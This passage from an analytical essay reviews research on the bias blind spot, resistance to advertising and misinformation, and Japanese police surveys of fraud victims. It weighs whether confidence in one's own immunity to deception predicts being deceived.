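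In another of their experiments, students read an article about how often people are unaware of what influences them and how little introspection reveals about it. Then, in what they thought was an unrelated study, they rated how susceptible they were to various biases compared with their classmates. They didn't rate themselves as less susceptible, while students who had read an article on another subject did. This supports the idea that trust in introspection contributes to the blind spot. It doesn't show that the article made anyone less biased, because the researchers measured only what the students said about themselves.

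The same reasoning may explain some of what people say about political and commercial messages. In another experiment in Pronin's chapter, students in California voted on proposals that were supposedly on the state ballot, such as a larger maximum cargo size at the Port of Los Angeles. The researchers chose proposals with no obvious political slant and randomly attributed each to the Democrats or the Republicans. The party label strongly influenced the votes, yet the voters rated their party's influence on them lower than observers did. Voters who had written down a thought about their party's position were more likely to admit its influence.

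Because the labels were assigned at random, their effect shows that the voters as a group were influenced by something other than the merits of the proposals. Few studies of the blind spot come as close to measuring persuasion. But the observers' estimates and the measured effect were on different scales, so it is unclear whether the estimates were accurate or too high.

People may recognise that an advertisement has influenced them when they can remember being moved by it. Gunther and Thorson found in 1992 that people thought most commercials influenced others more than themselves, but considered themselves more influenced than others when a commercial aroused strong emotion. Other advertising works by making a product familiar, and someone who searches their memory for that effect will probably find nothing.

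### Whether the question creates the gap

The gap is easy to reproduce. According to Mandel and colleagues, Chandrashekar and colleagues replicated findings from the 2002 studies in preregistered experiments, in which researchers fix their plans before collecting data. In two experiments of their own, with 1,057 participants in total, Mandel and colleagues found a gap for every bias they asked about. In the first, participants rated themselves at 4.20 and the average respondent at 4.73 on a seven-point scale.

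These researchers doubted the explanation. Participants in such surveys first read that people tend to show a certain bias, then rate how strongly the average respondent shows it. Those who give a high rating may only be accepting what they have just read, and the description doesn't commit them to saying the same about themselves. The gap would then result from an ordinary rule of conversation, that people take what they are told to be true and relevant, and would not show that they are blind to their own bias.

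Mandel and colleagues tested two predictions of this account and confirmed both. In the first experiment, 74.4% of participants rated others above the midpoint of the scale, but only 49.6% rated themselves above it. Ratings of others also varied less than self-ratings, as one would expect if the description constrained them.

Both patterns are compatible with the conversational account, but they would probably occur even if it were wrong, so they give little reason to prefer it. If people rate others higher for any reason, more of their ratings of others will tend to fall above the middle. And even if everyone is perfectly accurate, self-ratings should vary more than ratings of the average respondent, because individuals differ but are all rating the same average.

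Mandel and colleagues also drew support from the first survey of 2002, in which students rated one of their parents as well. They rated the parent as less biased than the average American and, on all but one of the biases, about the same as themselves. This fits the idea that general statements about people affect ratings of the average person but not of someone the rater knows well. Pronin and her co-authors had attributed the result to a reluctance to claim superiority over a family member. The students' ratings of procrastination are harder to reconcile with the conversational account, because they presumably read about it in the same wording as the other tendencies, yet rated their classmates as no more prone to it than themselves.

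The 2022 experiments also tested the introspection illusion. Pronin and Kugler had reported that people say they rely mostly on their own thoughts when judging themselves and on general behaviour when judging others. In Mandel and colleagues' second experiment, with 404 participants, people said they relied more on general behaviour in both cases, though by a somewhat smaller margin when judging themselves. This only weakly reproduced the original result. The difference between a participant's strategies for judging self and others explained about 1% of the variation in the size of the blind spot.

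This weakens the case for the illusion, but by less than it seems, because the evidence relies on participants' reports of how they reached their judgements. If people cannot observe their own mental processes well, as the theory holds, they may not know how much they relied on introspection. The same objection applies to the reports that Pronin and Kugler collected. The purple paper study avoids this problem because the researchers changed what the students could infer from their feelings instead of asking how they reached their answers.

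### Whether ability protects

In 2012, West, Meserve and Stanovich found that people who scored higher on several cognitive measures had slightly larger blind spots about their own biases. The measures included a test of reflective thinking and self-reported results on the SAT, an American university admission test. The higher scorers were not generally less biased on the study's tasks, so their higher opinion of themselves was not justified there.

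The *New Yorker* covered the study under the headline "Why smart people are stupid". *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that the headline misrepresented the finding. West and colleagues had written that most biases are less common among people of higher cognitive ability, but that the blind spot is not. Their study suggests that intelligence does not help people notice their own biases, but it gives no reason to think that intelligent people are generally more biased.

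In *Bias Blind Spot*, Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues (2015) considered whether people with large blind spots are poor decision makers who do not know it, or good ones who rightly consider themselves less biased than others, or whether the blind spot has little to do with the quality of their decisions. They built a questionnaire covering 14 biases to measure the blind spot as a stable personal trait, and found it largely independent of intelligence and general decision-making ability. According to Mandel and colleagues, the blind spot had no relation to self-reported verbal SAT scores and a small negative relation to mathematics scores, whereas West and colleagues had found a positive relation.

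The results may conflict because West and colleagues asked about errors of reasoning, while Scopelliti and colleagues asked mostly about social biases such as stereotyping. Mandel and colleagues' first experiment makes this explanation unlikely. They used Scopelliti and colleagues' 14 items, but measured ability with a test instead of remembered SAT scores, and found that abler participants had larger blind spots (a correlation of .20). Their second experiment, which asked about both kinds of bias, found the same correlation. Unreliable self-reports of SAT scores could explain the conflicting results, but differences between the samples could also have contributed.

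A correlation of .20 is small, accounting for about 4% of the variation. It also arose differently in each experiment. In the first, more able participants rated themselves as less biased. In the second, their self-ratings were about the same as other participants', but they rated other people as more biased.

The second experiment also compared the blind spot with behaviour. Participants completed tasks designed to produce six biases, and each participant saw only one of the two versions of each task. One of the biases was anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls people's estimates towards it. This bias was strong, with average answers of about 190 on one version and 845 on the other. People with higher ability scores were less biased on three of the six tasks.

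Mandel and colleagues tested whether people with larger blind spots really were less biased by checking whether the difference between a task's two versions affected them less. It did for the halo effect, but not significantly for any of the other five biases. On this evidence, people's belief that they are less biased than others is a very poor guide to whether they are.

That conclusion needs some caution. No participant saw both versions of a task, so the researchers could not measure any one person's bias directly, and their method could easily miss a weak relationship. They also compared performance with the gap between the two ratings. Comparing it with people's ratings of themselves alone would have tested more directly whether those who say "I seldom do this" are right.

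Scopelliti and colleagues found that people with larger blind spots paid less attention to other people's advice and benefited less from training intended to reduce a different bias. In a summary from Carnegie Mellon University, where several of the researchers worked, Scopelliti added that such people are less accurate at judging their abilities relative to others'. People who thought themselves less biased were therefore harder to influence in one sense, but their resistance to advice and training that could have improved their judgement is no evidence that they would resist manipulation.

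### Doctors and forensic examiners

Even professionals who know which influences to expect can see bias in others but not in themselves. Drug companies have long given doctors gifts and meals, and doctors know these are meant to influence prescribing. For *Of principles and pens*, Steinman, Shlipak and McPhee (2001) surveyed residents, who are doctors still in hospital training. They found that 61% said promotions did not influence their own prescribing, but only 16% thought other physicians were similarly unaffected.

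The two figures need not conflict, because the other 39% did not claim to be unaffected. The residents only gave their opinions, so the survey cannot show how many of the 61% were mistaken. A doctor could be mistaken because, looking back on a prescription, she will remember the patient's symptoms and her reasons for choosing the drug, but is unlikely to remember a drug company's lunch influencing her choice.

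In *The effects of pharmaceutical firm enticements on physician prescribing patterns* (1992), Orlowski and Wateska compared doctors' predictions about their own prescribing with hospital records. They interviewed doctors whom drug companies had invited to all-expenses-paid symposia at holiday resorts. Most of the doctors said the trips would not change their prescribing. After the symposia, their hospital's use of the two promoted drugs more than doubled, a change that differed significantly from the pattern at other large hospitals.

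This is a prediction gap of sorts, but the researchers counted the hospital's total use of each drug, not each doctor's prescriptions. So they could not compare what a doctor said with what that doctor did, and a minority of doctors might have caused most of the increase. Some doctors may also have learned good reasons for using the drugs. If so, ordinary persuasion rather than manipulation changed their prescribing, though they were still wrong to predict that nothing would change.

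A later study of far more doctors, *Pharmaceutical Industry–Sponsored Meals and Physician Prescribing Patterns for Medicare Beneficiaries* (DeJong et al., 2016), combined American data on company payments with prescriptions under Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. Doctors who had accepted even one meal from the maker of a promoted drug prescribed that drug at a higher rate than doctors who had accepted none. The meals may not have caused the difference, because sales representatives could have concentrated on doctors who already liked the drug. The data also did not include whether doctors considered themselves immune to such influence, so they cannot show whether those who did were any less affected.

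The evidence on the blind spot among forensic examiners, who compare fingerprints and other evidence for the courts, consists of the examiners' own opinions. Mandel and colleagues cite a survey by Kukucka and colleagues (2017) in which examiners regarded bias as a problem among other forensic experts but saw much less of it in their own judgements. To test whether they are right about themselves, researchers would have to give them the same evidence with different background information about the suspect, such as a reported confession, and see whether their conclusions changed. Examiners can't easily find out from their own cases, because a conviction that seems to confirm an examiner's conclusion may have happened because the court believed the examiner.

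## Advertisements with false experts and a treatment that reduced their effect

People who look at advertisements, like forensic examiners, seldom find out that something has swayed their judgement, but in an experiment researchers can tell them within minutes. In *Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability* (2002), Sagarin, Cialdini and colleagues taught students to tell real experts from false ones in advertisements. In the last of their three experiments, they also showed some students that a false expert had just fooled them.

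The illusion of invulnerability is the belief that harms that happen to others, such as being deceived, are unlikely to happen to oneself. In 1986, Perloff and Fetzer published a study of how vulnerable people think they and others are to such harms. FORRT's *Self–other judgments and perceived vulnerability to victimization*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one attempt to replicate their work, which only partly succeeded in 2020. Even a perfect replication would not show whether people who feel safe are wrong. Sagarin's team went further by measuring how students responded to advertisements.

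### A lesson on real and false authorities

Following expert advice is usually sensible, and advertisers can exploit this habit by hiring someone who only looks like an expert. In *Creating Critical Consumers*, Sagarin and Cialdini (2004) contrast the Surgeon General, the United States government's leading spokesperson on public health, with an actor who plays a doctor on television. Viewers have a reason to think well of a medical product if the Surgeon General endorses it, but the actor, who gives them no such reason, may still convince those who trust anyone who looks like an authority.

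The treatment was a short written lesson that replaced this rule of thumb with a better one: check whether the person really is an authority on the product. In Experiment 1, with 241 students, advertisements with false experts became less persuasive after the lesson, and those with genuine experts more persuasive.

The increased trust in genuine experts matters because a lesson that only made students suspicious of advertising would have lowered both ratings. Researchers who test people only on deceptive messages cannot tell better judgement from general distrust. Johnson and Madsen (2024), in *Inoculation hesitancy*, mention this problem with online games that teach players to recognise misinformation. Games that give no feedback may mainly make players more sceptical of both accurate and false information.

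The students could presumably guess which advertisements the researchers wanted them to reject, and may have answered accordingly. Experiment 2 makes this less likely to be the whole explanation, because the resistance extended to examples the lesson had not covered, lasted beyond the day of the lesson, and appeared outside the laboratory, where students had less reason to think about what the researchers wanted.

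Sagarin and Cialdini report that it was far easier with the lesson to reduce misplaced distrust of real experts than misplaced trust in false ones. They suggest this is because people have limited attention, and following an easy rule for accepting a message takes less of it than resisting one. On this account, students can simply take the advice of an expert they recognise as genuine, but they still have to work against the impression an actor makes after they spot him.

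### Telling students they can be fooled and showing them

Students may also have seen no need to resist. In a pilot study, students thought that advertising influenced other people but that they were fairly immune. Someone who believes this can understand a lesson about false experts and still think it is useful mainly for others. According to Sagarin and Cialdini, people who do not feel vulnerable do not take warnings seriously and are not motivated to learn.

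In Experiment 3, with 320 students, the researchers compared two ways of convincing people that they could be fooled. They just told one group this. They had a second group rate an advertisement with a false expert, then showed these students that it had fooled them. Only the second group became significantly more resistant to false experts than a control group.

The introspection illusion may explain why telling students that advertisements could fool them was not enough. A student who hears this may search her memory for a time when she was fooled, find nothing, and conclude that the warning applies to others. It is harder for her to dismiss the rating she has just given an advertisement, because it records how she responded before she knew what to look for. Similarly, most of Pronin's students who had rated themselves above average stood by their ratings after a warning, though an article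 about the limits of introspection made other students more modest.

The demonstration showed students who felt immune how they had actually responded. By also asking each student beforehand whether false experts could influence them, researchers could use the same procedure to estimate the likelihood ratio for claims of resistance.

There are statistical reasons for caution about the comparison between telling and showing. If the three groups were the same size, each had about 107 students, and a study that small would probably have missed an effect of a quarter of a standard deviation. Telling students may therefore have helped a little. And even if only one treatment differs significantly from the control group, the two treatments may not differ significantly from each other.

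The other reason is that the demonstration also gave students practice in judging an advertisement, along with feedback, and may have annoyed them. An annoyed student might give the next false expert a low rating without feeling any more vulnerable.

Coutinho and Sagarin (2007), in *Instilling Resistance to Scarcity Advertisement*, studied first-year psychology students using advertisements that present a product as scarce. This claim is useful to buyers if the product is about to sell out, but misleading if the warehouse is full. The researchers showed one group of students that illegitimate scarcity advertisements had misled them. They told two other groups that some advertisements use scarcity illegitimately, and had one of these groups also rate how convincing they found a set of advertisements. All three groups then learned two rules for telling legitimate from illegitimate uses of scarcity.

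The students who had experienced being misled were substantially more resistant. They saw an intent to manipulate in the illegitimate advertisements and found them unpersuasive. Practice at rating advertisements is unlikely to explain the result, since one of the other groups had also rated them, but annoyance at being misled might. The study extends the finding to a second kind of appeal, but Sagarin worked on both studies, so a replication by an independent team would be stronger evidence.

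The 2002 experiments used printed advertisements that made one kind of appeal, and followed the students for only a short time. The short follow-up matters because, as Johnson and Madsen note, the effects of training against misinformation tend to fade without regular reminders. Printed advertisements are also easier to resist than a fraudster on the telephone, because a reader can put the page down and the advertisement can't change tactics when the reader hesitates.

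Sagarin and colleagues thought that longer, interactive training might work much better than their brief written materials. If they are right, a keeper might learn more from losing a practice conversation than from a warning that AI systems are persuasive.

### Guarding against the wrong influences

Even people who accept that they are vulnerable may protect themselves against the wrong thing. In 1994, Wilson and Brekke introduced the term "mental contamination" for unwanted judgements, emotions or behaviour caused by unconscious or uncontrollable mental processes. For example, an interviewer who has argued against hiring someone may wonder whether the applicant's race influenced her.

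According to Wilson and Brekke, she can correct her judgement only if she meets four conditions. She must notice that something may have influenced her, want to correct for it, know the direction and size of its effect, and be able to adjust her judgement accordingly. She will remain biased if she underestimates the influence, and will favour the applicant unfairly if she overestimates it.

A warning helps with the first condition but not necessarily the others, so its effects should vary. Wilson and Brekke, quoted in Econlib (2010), summarise studies that warned people about a possible bias or drew their attention to it. Awareness removed the bias in some studies, but in others people corrected for it too little. The advertising experiments fit this account fairly well. The lesson on experts taught students which advertisements to trust less and which to trust more, and the demonstration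 gave them a reason to apply the lesson to themselves.

People guard against influence based on their own theories of how it works, which may be wrong. Many believe advertisers can control them with subliminal messages, which appear too briefly or faintly to notice. Wilson, Houston and Meyers reported in 1998 that people expected subliminal messages to influence them more than ordinary advertisements, although the ordinary ones were more effective. Viewers who hold this belief will worry about hidden messages and relax during ordinary commercials. They may also sincerely say that advertising does not work on them, because they have never noticed it working the way they imagine.

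An experiment with 173 students by Verwijmeren and colleagues, described in The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, suggests that the fear of subliminal messages has some basis. The researchers showed students the name of a soft drink for 17 milliseconds, while a control group saw no name. Thirsty students who had seen a name were more likely to pick that drink in a hypothetical choice between two brands, unless the researchers had warned them that a subliminal message was coming and could affect their behaviour.

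Here, a warning alone was enough to protect the students. It told them what kind of influence to expect and when. It also did not threaten their pride, since nobody expects to notice a word that appears for a sixtieth of a second. Students may find it harder to accept that a fake doctor could fool them, because they think they would notice.

A survey of 565 Belgian adults suggests that feeling well informed about advertising isn't much protection either. In *The influence of advertising on compulsive buying*, Mikołajczak-Degrauwe and Brengman (2013) asked respondents how confident they were that they understood marketers' tactics. The average answer was 5.5 out of 7. More confident people reported slightly less compulsive buying (a correlation of −.13), but confidence accounted for less than 2% of the variation. Even this weak relationship may exist because people who often buy things they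 regret lose confidence as a result. The survey also measured confidence rather than knowledge, so it can't show whether people who understand the tactics are better protected.

### People who feel safe and the offer of protection

Researchers have developed many kinds of training in resisting persuasion, much of it based on inoculation theory. This theory holds that people can build resistance to a persuasive message by first meeting a weakened version of it, much as a vaccine prepares the body for a virus. McGuire developed the theory in the early 1960s, and *Forewarned and forearmed* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) notes that researchers often trace work on resistance back to him.

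McGuire and Papageorgis tested the idea in 1961, in an experiment that Fransen (2023) describes. Some participants read weak arguments against a view they held, some read arguments for it, and some read nothing. All of them later faced a strong attack on the view, which had the least effect on those who had read the weak arguments against it. Supporting arguments, unlike weak opposing ones, give people no experience of an attack. The demonstration in Experiment 3 similarly exposed students to a harmless deception before they faced others.

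More recent training aims to protect people against misinformation in general. Some of it uses two- to three-minute videos to explain five techniques: emotional language, incoherent arguments, false dichotomies, scapegoating and personal attacks. When researchers ran such videos as advertisements on YouTube, viewers' recognition of the techniques improved by 5–6%. But in most studies of inoculation, researchers have paid people to complete the training. Outside the laboratory, people have to choose it, and those who feel safe from manipulation may see no need for it.

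Johnson and Madsen use the term "inoculation hesitancy" for being unmotivated to take part in such training or avoiding it outright. In June 2023 they asked 151 American adults to rate themselves and the average person on separate seven-point scales. The average ratings were:

| Question | Self | Average person |
|---|---|---|
| How often do they come across misinformation? | 4.32 | 4.95 |
| How concerned are they about it? | 5.51 | 4.25 |
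| How good are they at detecting it? | 5.49 | 3.95 |
| How much would they benefit from training videos? | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| How likely are they to watch the videos? | 4.52 | 3.48 |

The largest gap was in the ability to detect misinformation, at about one and a half standard deviations. Participants also thought that the average person would benefit more from training than they themselves would, as would be expected if people who feel safe see less need for protection.

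However, the gap in expected benefit was small, and participants' average rating of their own benefit was well above the midpoint of 4. They also considered themselves more likely to watch the videos than the average person, though this may be another flattering self-description, since nobody offered them a video. Johnson and Madsen did not examine whether confidence made people reluctant, and they note that other causes are possible.

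Some participants may also have been right about their ability to spot misinformation. Seven in ten had at least an associate's degree, which usually takes two years of college, so they may well have been better at it than the average person. The researchers did not test this ability, and suggest that future studies include a quiz. People who are right to feel safe lose little by skipping the training.

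A second survey, of 210 people, showed that trust in the source also matters. On the same scale, they rated their likelihood of watching training videos at 4.52 if the videos came from Harvard University, 3.21 if from the technology company Meta, and 2.22 if from the Russian government. Refusing to learn about manipulation from a source one considers manipulative is little evidence of overconfidence. Even for Harvard's videos, participants rated their likelihood of benefiting (4.82) above their likelihood of watching, so some people may admit that they need training but not want to make the effort.

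Health research provides better evidence that feeling safe discourages people from protecting themselves. Johnson and Madsen cite a meta-analysis which found that people who feel more vulnerable to a health problem are more likely to take steps to prevent it. If the same is true of manipulation, voluntary training will tend to miss the people who most overestimate their resistance. A demonstration like the one in Experiment 3 could correct their overconfidence, but only if they agreed to take part.

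The YouTube advertisements avoided this difficulty by reaching viewers who had not chosen to be trained. Johnson and Madsen see ethical problems with this approach and with concealing who is behind the training. The videos credited several universities but did not mention Google, whose Jigsaw unit had helped to develop them.

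## Fraud victims who had been sure they would not be deceived

If feeling safe from manipulation makes people careless, confident people should be unusually common among fraud victims. Japanese police forces have asked many victims how safe they had felt. Several of their surveys cover "It's me" fraud (*ore ore sagi*), in which a caller poses as a son or grandson who has had an accident or is in trouble at work and needs money at once. The police class it as "special fraud", a category of crimes in which strangers win someone's trust, usually by telephone, and then take their money. Losses from special fraud almost doubled in 2025, to 142.3 billion yen in 27,832 reported cases, according to the Nippon.com article *Fake Police Scams Double in Japan as Financial Losses from Fraud Soar*.

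### Where the figure of 95.2% comes from

In a survey that Japan's National Police Agency ran between August and November 2018, 95.2% of victims of "It's me" fraud had thought they would not become victims, according to *Psychosocial characteristics of victims of special fraud among Japanese older adults* (Ueno, Arakawa and colleagues, 2022). The police asked people who had already lost money what they had thought, before the call or email came, about the possibility of becoming a victim of special fraud. Kitamura (2023) reproduces the question and the answers in *The Continuing Cunning of "It's Me" Fraud*. More than nine in ten of the 354 victims were 65 or older, and 84% were women.

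This figure alone cannot show that confidence is dangerous. If 95% of all older people feel equally safe, the victims were no more confident than anyone else. The police put the same question to three other groups who had received such calls, which allows a comparison.

| Group | People | Thought it would not happen to them | Thought it probably would not | Thought it might |
|---|---|---|---|---|
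| Lost money | 354 | 78.2% | 16.9% | 4.8% |
| Believed the caller, but staff at a bank, shop or delivery firm stopped them | 187 | 78.0% | 15.1% | 7.0% |
| Believed the caller, but their family stopped them | 130 | 71.5% | 16.2% | 12.3% |
| Saw through the call themselves | 428 | 56.8% | 28.3% | 14.9% |

Of the people who saw through the call, 85.1% had expected to be safe, compared with 95.2% of those who yielded. The likelihood ratio, resisters to yielders, is therefore 85.1 ÷ 95.2, or about 0.89. Because the ratio is below 1, a person's claim to be safe is slight evidence that they would yield. People whom a clerk or relative stopped also count as yielders, because the caller had convinced them, but including them only raises the ratio to 0.91. For the firmest answer alone, the ratio is 56.8 ÷ 76.9, or 0.74. With groups of this size, chance is a very unlikely explanation for the difference.

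A ratio of 0.74 is compatible with most confident people being right. Kitamura also cites a 2020 survey of 2,083 people aged 60 or over, in which nearly 80% of those who had recently taken a fraudulent call said they recognised it during the call. If 80% of people would see through such a call, a listener should lower that estimate to about 75% for someone who firmly denies that they could become a victim, and raise it to about 90% for someone who admits that it might happen. As with the sales pitch, the admission is more informative than the denial, partly because so few people make it.

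### What the victims had been confident about

The police asked about becoming a victim rather than about resistance. People can expect to stay safe because they think they would see through a fraudster, or because they doubt that one will ever call. Among the confident victims of 2018, who could give more than one reason, 57.0% said they had trusted themselves to recognise a relative's voice or a lie, and 38.9% had thought that fraud had nothing to do with them. The Nagano Prefectural Police's *Survey of Victims of Telephone Money Fraud in 2025* (2026) found almost the same split. Of 226 victims, 204 had thought they would not be deceived, including 118 who had been confident of seeing through a fraud and 80 who had thought it was irrelevant to them.

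Only the people who trusted their own judgement were claiming they could resist deception. *It's Me Again*, another Nippon.com article that apparently also describes the 2018 survey, reports that nearly 60% of victims had been confident that nobody could trick them. That figure is much lower than 95.2%, but closer to what people usually mean by overconfidence.

The prediction "it will not happen to me" is correct for nearly everyone. Ueno and colleagues calculate that police recorded 11,556 victims of special fraud among Japan's 36.17 million people aged 65 or over in 2020, or 0.032%. The true figure is higher, because many victims tell nobody. Nishida, in *Fraud on the Line*, attributes their silence partly to shame at having fallen for the trick so easily. Even if police had recorded only one victim in ten, fewer than one older person in 300 would have become a victim that year.

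Confidence based on having heard of the trick gave little protection. Between 96% and 98% of each group in the 2018 survey had known about "It's me" fraud before the call, so this knowledge did not distinguish those who lost money from those who hung up. In a survey of 628 victims by the Aichi Prefectural Police (2022), 92.5% of those who fell for "It's me" fraud had known the method.

Knowing the method may protect people more when the fraud is less famous. The Hokkaido Police (2025) surveyed 2,328 people whom fraudsters had targeted with various schemes, most often demands for payment of invented bills. Of those who believed the fraudster, only about a fifth had already known the method, compared with 43.8% of those who did not believe. In Nagano, every victim had heard of "It's me" fraud, but only 58.0% knew about invented bills and 39.8% about false refunds. Someone who says "I know about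 phone scams" may therefore know only one kind well.

The people who saw through the calls in 2018 had different reasons for their confidence. According to Ueno and colleagues, they were less likely than the others to say that fraud had nothing to do with them. They more often said they knew the methods in detail, always consulted someone or had already taken precautions. Asking people why they feel safe may therefore be more informative than asking only whether they do.

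### Confidence remembered after the event

People gave all these answers after they knew how the call had ended, which is a serious weakness. A victim may exaggerate her earlier confidence because the fraud shocked her, or because doing so makes the fraudster seem cleverer. Someone who hung up may wrongly remember being on guard all along. Either error would make confidence look more dangerous than it is. But victims may also decide in hindsight that they always had doubts, which would make confidence look less dangerous than it is.

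In September 2020, Osaka Prefecture asked 1,000 residents aged 60 or over, most of whom had never lost money to fraud, whether they thought they would become victims. In this *Osaka Q-Net* survey on preventing special fraud, 65.4% thought they would not or probably would not. That figure is not directly comparable with the 95.2% for victims, because the Osaka survey had an extra answer, "I don't know", which 17.7% chose. Excluding those respondents raises the confident share to 79.5% and removes about half of the difference.

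The two surveys differ more in the share of people who gave the firmest answer. Leaving out the undecided again, 29% of the Osaka residents thought that they would not become victims, rather than that they probably would not. In the police survey, 57% remembered being that sure even among people who had seen through the call. These people had lost nothing, so embarrassment cannot explain their answer. Perhaps people who have just dealt with a fraudster remember their earlier views as firmer than they were, though the two surveys also differed in who took part and how.

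The answers offered to respondents matter at least as much. The Hokkaido police asked people what they had done or thought to avoid becoming victims. Only 17.7% of those who believed the fraudster said they had thought they would not be deceived, while 61.5% said they had not thought about it at all. Among those who did not believe the fraudster, the figures were 6.4% and 33.7%. The likelihood ratio is 6.4 ÷ 17.7, or 0.36, which makes the claim look like a much worse sign than it did in 2018.

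Part of that difference probably comes from how the question was asked. The percentages add up to about 100, so each person seems to have given only one answer. Nearly half of the people who escaped said they had planned to contact the police or consult someone, and some of them may also have felt confident but had no way to say so. They may also have acted on the spur of the moment and later remembered it as a plan.

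### Victims and non-victims in Kyoto

Ueno and colleagues compared 56 older people who had reported a special fraud to the Kyoto police with 99 who had never been victims. "It's me" fraud accounted for only two of the 56 cases. Most victims had believed someone who claimed that their bank account had a problem or that they were due a refund, and who then asked for their card and PIN.

Participants rated the statement "I am confident that I will not be scammed" from 0 (not applicable) to 3 (applicable). In the same sitting, victims rated both how they remembered feeling before the fraud and how they felt now. They averaged 2.20 for before the fraud and 1.82 for now, while non-victims averaged 1.37. The victims' remembered confidence was 0.83 points higher than the non-victims' confidence, a large difference of roughly 0.9 standard deviations.

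The victims' current rating, which does not depend on memory, was still 0.45 higher than the non-victims', a statistically significant difference. Ueno and colleagues suggest that such confidence may be hard to change even after a fraud, citing earlier research in which older adults were slow to revise their estimates when told how common a misfortune was. But victims who now feel safe may have good reason to, because they have learned how the trick works. On several other items, such as interest in tempting offers, the victims now rated themselves less vulnerable than the non-victims did.

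These averages do not yield a likelihood ratio, which would require the number of people in each group who gave each answer. The researchers did estimate that every extra point of confidence multiplied the odds of being in the victim group by 3.24 (with a 95% confidence interval from 1.98 to 5.29), after taking account of characteristics such as sex and how often people went out. If that held across the whole scale, moving from 0 to 3 would multiply the odds by

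3.24³ ≈ 34

The national survey gives a much smaller figure. There, the odds of having lost money rather than having seen through the call were only about 3.4 times as high for people who gave the most confident answer as for those who gave the least confident:

(78.2 ÷ 56.8) ÷ (1.4 ÷ 3.5) ≈ 3.4

The comparison is rough because the two questions were worded differently and only about 20 people in these two groups of the national survey gave the least confident answer. Still, a tenfold difference needs explaining, and there are good reasons to trust the Kyoto figure less. Some of the 99 non-victims in Kyoto may never have had a call from a fraudster, so they had not necessarily resisted one. The statistical procedure also selected its predictors from 19 candidates with only 56 victims in the sample, which tends to exaggerate the importance of the predictors it selects.

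The scale is also partly circular, because its nine items add up to a score for vulnerability to scams and confidence raises that score. The victims' remembered total was 1.74 points higher than the non-victims', and almost half of the difference came from the confidence item. A reader who saw only the totals could conclude that confident people are vulnerable, when the scale partly defines them that way. According to Ueno and colleagues, an American scale of susceptibility to telemarketing fraud also includes confidence in not being scammed.

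### Recording confidence first

Researchers can avoid relying on victims' memories by asking people how confident they are and then waiting to see who becomes a victim. But at the recorded rate of special fraud, 0.032% a year, they would have to follow about 175,000 older people for a year to observe 56 victims, the number who took part in the Kyoto study.

A broader definition of fraud makes such research easier. Ueno and colleagues describe a 2016 longitudinal study by Lichtenberg and co-workers of 4,661 Americans over 50, of whom 4.3%, or about 200, had been victims of fraud. Fraud was more common among those who were younger, better educated or more depressed. Ueno and colleagues do not list confidence among the study's predictors, but a study of this size that measured confidence at the start could detect a fairly modest relationship with fraud. It would still have to distinguish people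 who resisted fraudsters from people who never met one. Better-educated people, for example, may have had more money to invest and so more dealings in which somebody could cheat them.

Researchers can also stage the fraud themselves. In 2014, Scheibe and co-workers tested whether a warning would protect people who had already been victims of real fraud. Someone with telemarketing experience telephoned the participants with a fake appeal for donations, and the researchers recorded who agreed to receive a package containing an invoice. Forewarning reduced susceptibility, as the title of their article states. Everyone in a study like this gets a call, so researchers could ask participants a few weeks earlier how confident they are that they could resist fraud, then compare their answers with how they responded to the same pitch. The police surveys don't allow this comparison. Ueno and colleagues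 note the ethical difficulty of deceiving people who may find the experience distressing.

Phishing tests use the same method on a larger scale and with less harm to the participants. An employer sends its staff harmless imitations of fraudulent emails and counts who clicks on the link. If the staff have rated their confidence beforehand, the likelihood ratio can be calculated from the counts. A single email is a poor measure of a person, however, because an employee who is expecting a parcel may click on a fake delivery notice that she would delete on any other day. Such chance events would partly hide any relationship between confidence and clicking. Several emails spread over months would give a fairer test.

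### How confidence might raise the risk

Many people who work on fraud prevention in Japan think that confidence itself puts people in danger. *"I Won't Be Deceived!" Is That Really True?* (2018), an article in a Japanese personal finance magazine, warns that people who believe they cannot be deceived leave themselves unguarded. It draws on *A Behavioral Insight Approach to Prevent Consumer Fraud* (Fukuhara, 2017), which used behavioural economics to analyse real cases. Cases of successful fraud can illustrate how confidence might put people at risk, but they cannot test whether it does, because they leave out confident people who were not deceived.

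Confidence could lead people to talk to fraudsters. The Kyoto victims recalled being quicker than non-victims to answer the phone (2.16 against 1.35 on the same scale) and more willing to listen to unknown visitors (1.43 against 0.89). Three-quarters of the victims had first heard from the fraudster by telephone. But Ueno and colleagues do not report whether the confident people answered more quickly. Loneliness or politeness could also make someone answer. In the 2018 survey, 21.4% of the confident victims had felt safe because they ignored unknown numbers or hung up on suspicious callers.

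There is limited evidence that confident people neglect precautions. The Shimane Prefectural Police surveyed 45 fraud victims from 2022 and found that about three in ten had taken no measures against fraud. Confidence that nobody would deceive them was among the main reasons they gave. However, only a few people gave these explanations, all after the event, and it is unknown whether precautions would have prevented the fraud.

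People who trust their ability to detect a lie may also rely on it when it fails. About 90% of the victims described in *It's Me Again* said the caller sounded so much like their son or grandson that they could not detect the deception. Many remembered feeling shocked, wanting only to help and having to act quickly. A mother who is sure she would know her son's voice might take the resemblance as proof, while a less confident mother would call him back. Nobody has tested this on the victims in these surveys, and the shock might have overwhelmed confident and less confident victims equally.

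The Nagano victims' most common reason for believing the caller was that they trusted the occupation he claimed to have. Of the 226 victims, 139 gave this reason, and 86 mentioned his polite manner. Trusting a claimed occupation is the same rule of thumb that misled students in the experiments on false experts. Someone who is very good at spotting nervous liars can still be defenceless against a calm one who claims to be a police officer.

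Most victims also consulted nobody before they paid. The share was 88.5% in Nagano, 86.4% in Hokkaido and 89% in Shimane. In a survey by the Nara Prefectural Police, *Results of the Special Fraud Questionnaire for 2022* (2023), 93.3% of 149 victims had consulted nobody, whereas 44% of the 1,472 people who had contacted the police before losing anything had talked to someone. The victims' explanations suggest that most of them kept silent because they had been deceived, rather than because they were overconfident. Of the 200 in Nagano who consulted nobody, 138 said it was because they believed the fraudster, 27 because he kept calling and left them no time, and 25 because he had told them not to. In Hokkaido, 63.7% had not suspected fraud and only 10.5% had wanted to solve the problem by themselves.

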